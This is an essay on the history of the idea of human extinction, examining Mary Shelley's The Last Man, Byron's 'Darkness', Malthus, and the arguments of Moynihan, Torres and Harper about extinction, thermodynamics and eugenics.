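Another doubt is how much of the book is about extinction. By Sussman's count, Lionel is alone for about twenty of the nearly five hundred pages. The rest is about what Shelley calls "the silver net of love and civilization", and Sussman connects it with an 1820s dispute over whether the state should pay poor people to emigrate. The government tried this in 1823 and 1824, sending people from Ireland to Canada and South Africa. Supporters said emigrants would remain members of the national family. Shelley's survivors emigrate too, but they leave nobody behind to remember them, and Lionel says "the name of England died when we left her".

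Sussman's reading makes the novel more political than Moynihan's short descriptions suggest. It also helps Moynihan's case, because the novel's long account of family, friendship and government shows what the plague destroys. Shelley even includes the generations who will never live, whom Byron left out. Before the plague takes hold in England, Lionel watches the schoolboys at Eton and thinks of them as future governors, lovers and fathers. "Thus man remains," he reflects, "while we the individuals pass away." The plague proves him wrong, and he later resolves that "some from among the family of man must survive" and makes this his task. Most of the novel is about the loss of something valuable, a theme only faintly present in "Darkness".

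### Malthus and Godwin

Shelley's plague scenes draw on Boccaccio, Defoe and the Book of Revelation, but Cameron argues that the novel is above all a response to the economist Thomas Malthus. Shelley's father, William Godwin, believed that humans could keep improving indefinitely. In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), Malthus objected that population tends to outgrow the food supply, so that misery always returns. Godwin published a long reply in 1820, and Shelley read the two books one after the other.

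Critics have usually assumed that Shelley kept to the ideas of her father, William Godwin. He had thought about human extinction, asking in 1798 whether the species would "continue forever". But Cameron thinks she largely took Malthus's side. Every form of government in the novel fails to protect people, and the crisis brings out their brutality. Lionel ends up a "wild-looking, unkempt, half-naked savage". Above all, humans obey the same natural laws as other living things. Malthus had complained that Godwin treated man too much as a purely intellectual being.

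This is more persuasive about Shelley's doubts over progress than about human nature. Paul (2024) reads the plague as an event that opens "utopian spaces for active cooperation", and one of the scenes Sussman discusses supports that reading. Refugees from North America, joined by Irish and English followers, march on London, and Adrian's forces go to meet them. When an invader dies in Adrian's arms, both sides throw down their weapons. People in the novel are capable of great kindness in a crisis, although it does not save them.

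Cameron also identifies three ways Shelley departs from Malthus. Shelley makes disease, not hunger, the main limit on population. She asks readers to feel for individuals, whereas Malthus reasoned about numbers from a distance. And while Malthus believed that a divine plan could account for suffering, nature in the novel acts blindly. The last difference matters most for Moynihan's argument. A Malthusian check has a function, because it brings the population back into line with the food supply, but Shelley's plague serves no purpose and continues long after there is plenty for everyone.

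### The idea of "Man"

Moynihan sees the discovery of extinction as an achievement of the Enlightenment, but Albernaz reads *The Last Man* as an attack on the Enlightenment's idea of humanity. Albernaz builds on a 1980 essay by the critic Barbara Johnson, who took the novel to be about a Western culture that could no longer represent the whole human race. He argues that "Man" in the book is a ranking with white Europeans at the top, presented as a description of everyone.

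The opening page gives him good evidence. Lionel calls England a mere speck on the globe, but says it outweighed more populous countries on "the scale of mental power". Albernaz sets the phrase beside the racial hierarchies of eighteenth-century writers such as Edward Long, a defender of slavery in Jamaica. Once Adrian begins to educate him, Lionel says he "began to be human" and compares himself to a sailor sighting America. Raymond hopes for "entire dominion over the elements and the mind of man" and goes to war against the Turks in the name of civilisation.

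Albernaz's central example is more open to dispute. Lionel comes home to look for his family and, in a dark room, a dying Black man clasps him and breathes in his face. Lionel throws him off and runs upstairs, where he finds his son dead. Lionel falls ill and is the only person in the novel to recover. Albernaz suggests that the encounter inoculates him, so that the last man survives at the expense of someone excluded from the idea of "Man". He sees the man's grasp as an offer of another kind of human relationship, which Lionel refuses.

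Lionel is plainly disgusted, and Shelley strikingly made the only explicitly Black character the source of his infection. But Lionel is searching for his child during a plague, so he has an obvious reason to break free. Another critic, Peter Melville, denies that Lionel catches the disease from this man. Albernaz concedes that the novel offers only glimpses of the alternative way of living he has in mind.

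Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that Enlightenment thinkers often extended their universal principles only to "certain demographics", with "tragic and criminal consequences". He maintains that "the basic ideal remains sound" and that earlier thinkers' failure to live up to it is no argument against it. According to Hear This Idea, he took up the history of ideas partly to oppose a "suspicious" style of scholarship that uses the past to discredit present values, and to show that there has been real progress.

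Moynihan and Albernaz disagree about whether the exclusions were a failure to apply the ideal or part of it from the beginning. Lionel's narration supports Albernaz's view as an account of how an English gentleman of Shelley's time might have thought, because Lionel ranks peoples even while he speaks for all of them. Even when he longs for any human company, he pictures a "wild and cruel Caribbee" and a "merciless Cannibal". This does not show that the ideal requires the ranking. Moynihan's concept of extinction does not require it, since it covers every member of the species, including those Lionel would have ranked lowest.

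## Do these works mark a stage in a discovery?

Philosophers and naturalists had been writing about human extinction for about fifty years before Grainville's novel came out. Moynihan himself collected many of the examples. They complicate his claim that the last man works mark a stage in a discovery, because a new stage should add something the earlier ones lacked.

### Earlier statements about extinction

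In 1750 the French surgeon Claude-Nicolas Le Cat published a theory that the Earth is repeatedly ruined and renewed. Moynihan recounts that a shocked reviewer noticed Le Cat had not promised that people would return after the next catastrophe. Le Cat replied that the ground already held enough bones to satisfy the curiosity of the new world's inhabitants, "if there be any". In RealClearBooks' *The End of Us*, Moynihan writes that a few years later Buffon imagined another form of life replacing humanity if it were annihilated.

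David Hume's statement is less definite than Moynihan suggests. In The Conversation, Moynihan quotes him as declaring that "man, equally with every animal and vegetable, will partake" in extinction. But in his essay, Hume writes that man will probably share in the world's ageing, from infancy to old age. Death is the natural conclusion, but Hume does not dwell on it.

Baron d'Holbach was much clearer in the 1770s. He ridiculed the belief that beings like us live on other planets, and saw that it had kept people from recognising that humanity could disappear for good. In the 1790s Immanuel Kant wrote that global peace might come "only in the vast graveyard of the human race". The Marquis de Sade declared that nothing would be more desirable than humanity's total extinction. William Godwin noted that "some of the profoundest enquirers" had lately become concerned with the subject.

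Most of these writers gave extinction a sentence or two, and some softened it. Buffon imagined a successor taking humanity's place. When someone at a dinner party in the 1760s asked Denis Diderot whether humans would die out, Diderot said yes, but added that they would evolve again after several million years.

So the fiction gave readers a reason to care about an idea that already existed. Nobody grieves over Hume's sentence, but Byron's readers watch a city starve, and Shelley's spend several hundred pages with characters whom the plague then kills. Moynihan dates the change in attitudes to extinction to the 1810s, when people began "more clearly regarding it as a moral tragedy". Poets and novelists were better placed than philosophers to bring about that change, and they could also reach a wider public. Coleridge had described a scorched and empty Earth five years before "Darkness", but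 only in a private notebook.

Most of the traceable influences run from philosophy and science to fiction. Godwin was Shelley's father, and Byron cited Cuvier. Scientists who learned anything about extinction from a poem or a novel are harder to find. Four years after *The Last Man* appeared, Charles Lyell was still suggesting that the iguanodon might return.

Moynihan is cautious about saying who came first. The comparison with fossils that he made to 80,000 Hours draws on the Signor-Lipps effect, the palaeontologists' name for the bias that an incomplete record creates. Most human thoughts have also left no record, so Moynihan defends the overall shape of the history, not each date in it.

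Moynihan also said what would change his mind. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane, when asked what would shake his confidence in evolution, answered "a Precambrian rabbit". Moynihan's equivalent would be a writer of 300 BC who wrote about humanity's future with as much insight and detail as the philosopher Toby Ord did in *The Precipice* (2020). Moynihan admits that this sets "the goalposts very wide", and it is hard to disagree. Neither Hume's clause nor Coleridge's note would pass such a test, yet Moynihan counts both as early signs of the modern idea. A fairer test would be whether any ancient sentence is as definite as d'Holbach's. Lucretius comes close, and Moynihan's detailed answer to him supports the theory better than the lack of an ancient writer comparable to Ord.

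The test also applies only to the Western tradition. An early Indian or Chinese writer on permanent extinction would challenge the subtitle of Moynihan's book, *How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction*, but would not refute his account of Europe.

### The debt to religion

The journalist Dorian Lynskey, in *Everything Must Go* (2024), describes Byron and Shelley as secularising prophecy. On this view, they took a religious form and removed God from it. Moynihan, by contrast, had said that apocalypse and extinction are entirely unrelated.

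These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Lynskey describes how the writers used their material, while Moynihan compares two concepts. Byron reworked Genesis and Revelation, and Shelley borrowed a Sibyl, to describe an event that has no place in Christian belief. But Byron's use of Revelation shows that "no relation" is too strong as a historical claim.

Moynihan later moved some way towards this position. *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates* returns to a dispute between two German philosophers about the idea of progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that progress is only a secular version of the Christian belief that history is heading for a final goal, and that modern thinkers have no right to it. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that they had not taken the idea from Christianity. In his account, when the apocalypse kept failing to arrive, people began to believe that they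 made their own history through the insights and inventions they accumulated. But Christianity had also taught them to expect an answer about where history was going. Progress filled the gap left by the failed prophecy, and people then stretched it to answer questions it could not.

Moynihan thinks something similar may be happening with extinction. His example is Bertrand Russell, a firm atheist who wrote with great self-pity about the death of the solar system. Moynihan argues that people feel cheated of an inheritance only if part of them still believes they deserved it, and in Russell's case that inheritance was eternal life.

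Moynihan still maintains that apocalypse completes the moral order, while extinction ends it. But he now accepts that traces of the older idea may "subtly contaminate" the newer one. He thinks he may have let this happen at the end of *X-Risk*, where he considered whether there is a cosmic imperative for intellect to triumph over nature. This is consistent with his comment to 80,000 Hours that the book gave humanity too much "unique significance".

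Blumenberg's theory fits the "last man" works. When Lionel Verney struggles with the thought of seasons that nobody perceives, he wants the universe to have a witness, and a Christian would have said it has one. Shelley and Byron offer no replacement for that witness, whereas Thomas Campbell brings back heaven.

### Three kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile P. Torres agrees with Moynihan that permanent human extinction is a modern idea but puts the decisive change later. *Human Extinction* (2024), Torres's history of the subject, runs from the earliest Greek philosophers to current work on existential risk. The terms that Torres defines in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (2026) help show what the ancients lacked.

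- Demographic extinction means that the species disappears entirely, though not necessarily forever.
- Terminal extinction means that it disappears entirely and forever.
- Final extinction means that it disappears entirely and forever, and leaves no worthy successors.

The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born around 570 BC, believed in the demographic kind. Torres explains in Salon's *We're all gonna die!* (2023) that Xenophanes knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros, and concluded that the Earth alternates between wet and dry periods. He thought each wet period destroyed all human life, and that people later came back. He could therefore believe both that humanity would certainly die out and that it was indestructible.

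Torres argues that Christianity then made even demographic extinction almost unthinkable. If every person has an immortal soul, humanity is immortal too, and God's plan to reward the just and punish the wicked requires people to exist at the end. This fits Grainville's novel, in which humans stop reproducing but the dead rise to face judgement.

"Darkness" comes closest to final extinction, since nothing is left alive to succeed humanity. In *The Last Man*, extinction will be terminal once Lionel dies, assuming he is the last human. It is unclear whether it will also be final, because other animals survive and Lionel speculates about future minds. Whether the danger in *Frankenstein* counts as final extinction depends even more on what makes a successor "worthy". If Victor's creatures replaced humanity, a reader who sympathised with them might not call the result final extinction.

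Moynihan's definition of human extinction matches the terminal kind. His concern that something of value would be lost is closer to the final kind, especially now that he gives weight to beings other than humans.

### The second law of thermodynamics

Torres puts the turning point in the 1850s. In Salon, Torres distinguishes between what could happen in principle and what anyone expects to happen. No law of biology forbids unicorns, for example, but nobody expects to see one. Similarly, someone could stop believing that humanity is indestructible and still see no actual threat to it. According to Torres, the decline of religious belief in the nineteenth century made permanent extinction conceivable, and physicists then identified the first credible threat.

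The threat came from the second law of thermodynamics, according to which energy spreads out over time until none of it can do work. Physicists quickly saw that the sun would burn out and leave the Earth frozen. The universe as a whole would settle into a lifeless equilibrium, the "heat death". They expected this to take tens of millions of years.

Torres places Byron and Shelley just before this, as early signs that people were beginning to doubt that humanity was indestructible. In Salon, Torres mentions neither writer and is more dismissive of the disasters people imagined before the 1850s. The examples include global pandemics and sunspots that blot out the sun, which are close to the plots of *The Last Man* and "Darkness". Torres calls such scenarios "hardly more than hand-waving" and says few people took them seriously.

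This overlooks the public panic about the sun in 1816 and gives little credit to Lalande's calculations about comets or Buffon's estimate, based on experiments, of how long the Earth would stay habitable. Torres has a stronger case about scientific agreement, because before the 1850s there was no cause of human extinction that most scientists accepted as real.

Moynihan includes the heat death in his timeline but gives it a minor role. He dates the theory to 1865, when the German physicist Rudolf Clausius named entropy, and says the event was too distant to seem urgent. Torres has good evidence that it still affected how people felt. One scientist imagined the last humans as "a few scattered families" in snow huts near the equator. H. G. Wells brought the idea to a wide audience in *The Time Machine* (1895), whose hero travels to a cold, dark, lifeless Earth. Torres calls such a shared outlook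 an "existential mood". Moynihan and Torres may both be right, since a distant end could darken people's view of life without giving them anything to do about it.

They also date different events. Moynihan asks when people could first conceive of a universe that carries on without humanity, and Torres asks when they had strong reason to believe that this would happen. The last man works matter much more to Moynihan's question. On Torres's question, Byron looks more prescient than Shelley, because the frozen Earth that physicists predicted from the second law of thermodynamics resembles the world of "Darkness". The second law gives no reason to expect a disaster like Shelley's, which kills people but spares other animals.

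### After 1830

People usually keep a discovery once they have made it, but by Moynihan's own account this one lost ground within a few years of *The Last Man*. In the 1830s scientists stopped regarding catastrophes as respectable explanations for the history of the Earth and the heavens. They came to see the cosmos as stable, and for more than a century this view held back research into disasters that could affect the whole planet.

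Lyell did much to promote belief in an "invariable constancy in the order of nature", and he described extinctions as "merely local". Moynihan shows that a few years later, at most about a decade after Shelley's *The Last Man*, the theologian Edward Nares drew a comforting conclusion: "Here then is no extinction for us".

Lyell later changed his mind. By the late 1850s he was a close friend of Charles Darwin, and he wrote in his private notebooks that the law of extinction must be "the same for Man & Animals". He remained confident that "more intellectual beings" would follow, so in Torres's terms he had accepted terminal extinction but not final extinction.

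Other scientists took even longer to accept that extinction was permanent. Later in the century the palaeontologist Louis Dollo argued that organisms never return to an earlier form, even if the old conditions come back, which ruled out the return of Lyell's iguanodon. Moynihan has said that doubts about whether humanlike beings would evolve again took hold only with a 1964 paper by the biologist George Gaylord Simpson. If so, the discovery took about two centuries, and Byron and Shelley wrote near its start.

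Fiction writers, meanwhile, continued to imagine extinction independently of the geologists. In 1844 Vladimir Odoevsky published a story in which overpopulation and dwindling resources bring down civilisation. A "Last Messiah" appears and tells the weary survivors to blow up the planet, which they do. Like Shelley, Odoevsky was responding to Malthus, but he made people the cause of the disaster. Elsewhere he imagined machines that would drive off comets and control the climate.

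Moynihan calls Odoevsky's story the first speculation about omnicide, a word that the theatre critic Kenneth Tynan coined only in 1959. Kant's earlier remark about the graveyard might also count, since it suggests that people might achieve peace by killing one another off. But Odoevsky went beyond Kant's image by working out why people might choose to end their species and how they would do it.

"Discovery" still fits despite the setbacks after 1830. Nature never guaranteed humanity's survival or return, and people can learn something true and then neglect it. The setbacks count more heavily against a stronger claim in *X-Risk*, where Moynihan argues from Kant's philosophy that rational beings were bound to discover eventually that they could go extinct. Lyell was an able scientist who knew the evidence well, yet for more than twenty years his reasoning led him to the opposite view.

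### Darwin and eugenics

Moynihan treats Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) as another obstacle. Early evolutionary theory encouraged people to think that a species as adaptable as ours would keep improving, and they worried more about humanity degenerating than about it dying out. Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of *X-Risk*, takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that no text did more than *Origin* to change how the English-speaking world thought about human extinction in the nineteenth century.

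On Harper's reading, Darwin made extinction "boring" by attributing it to small changes over long periods rather than sudden upheavals that nobody could control. People could therefore see it coming and plan against it. Some planned to do so by controlling human breeding. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement in 1883, and by 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby was declaring that "eugenics is going to save the world". In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that "humanity will gradually destroy itself" unless eugenics was widely adopted.

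Harper's main complaint is that the word "eugenics" never appears in *X-Risk*, an omission he thinks is deliberate. When discussing Haldane, who wanted to use artificial wombs for eugenic ends, Moynihan refers to the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Near the end of the book he recommends "bioenhancement" as the way to avoid extinction, and Harper takes this as an attempt to make eugenics respectable again.

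The omission matters because Moynihan presents current research on existential risk, including the risk from AI, as the continuation of a project that began in the Enlightenment. He regards the danger from AI as real, and says that the religious echoes in debates about superintelligence are a reason to frame the problem carefully, not to dismiss it. But if today's researchers are continuing that project, they are also heirs to the British biologists who came in between. In his own timeline, Moynihan credits Haldane and the scientist J. D. Bernal with the first coherent synthesis of ideas about existential risk and humanity's long-term potential, around 1930, so readers need to know what else Haldane believed.

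The charge that Moynihan wants to rehabilitate eugenics is weaker. Deciding who may have children was central to the eugenicists' programme, and Moynihan does not propose it in the passages Harper quotes from *X-Risk*. Many of the eugenicists he cites feared the decline of civilisation or of their own race more than the end of the species, which supports Moynihan's view that worries about degeneration had displaced worries about extinction. Harper calls the aim of preventing extinction "laudable". Torres claims that the work of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, contains the ingredients for genocide, and Harper describes this claim as "rather hyperbolic".
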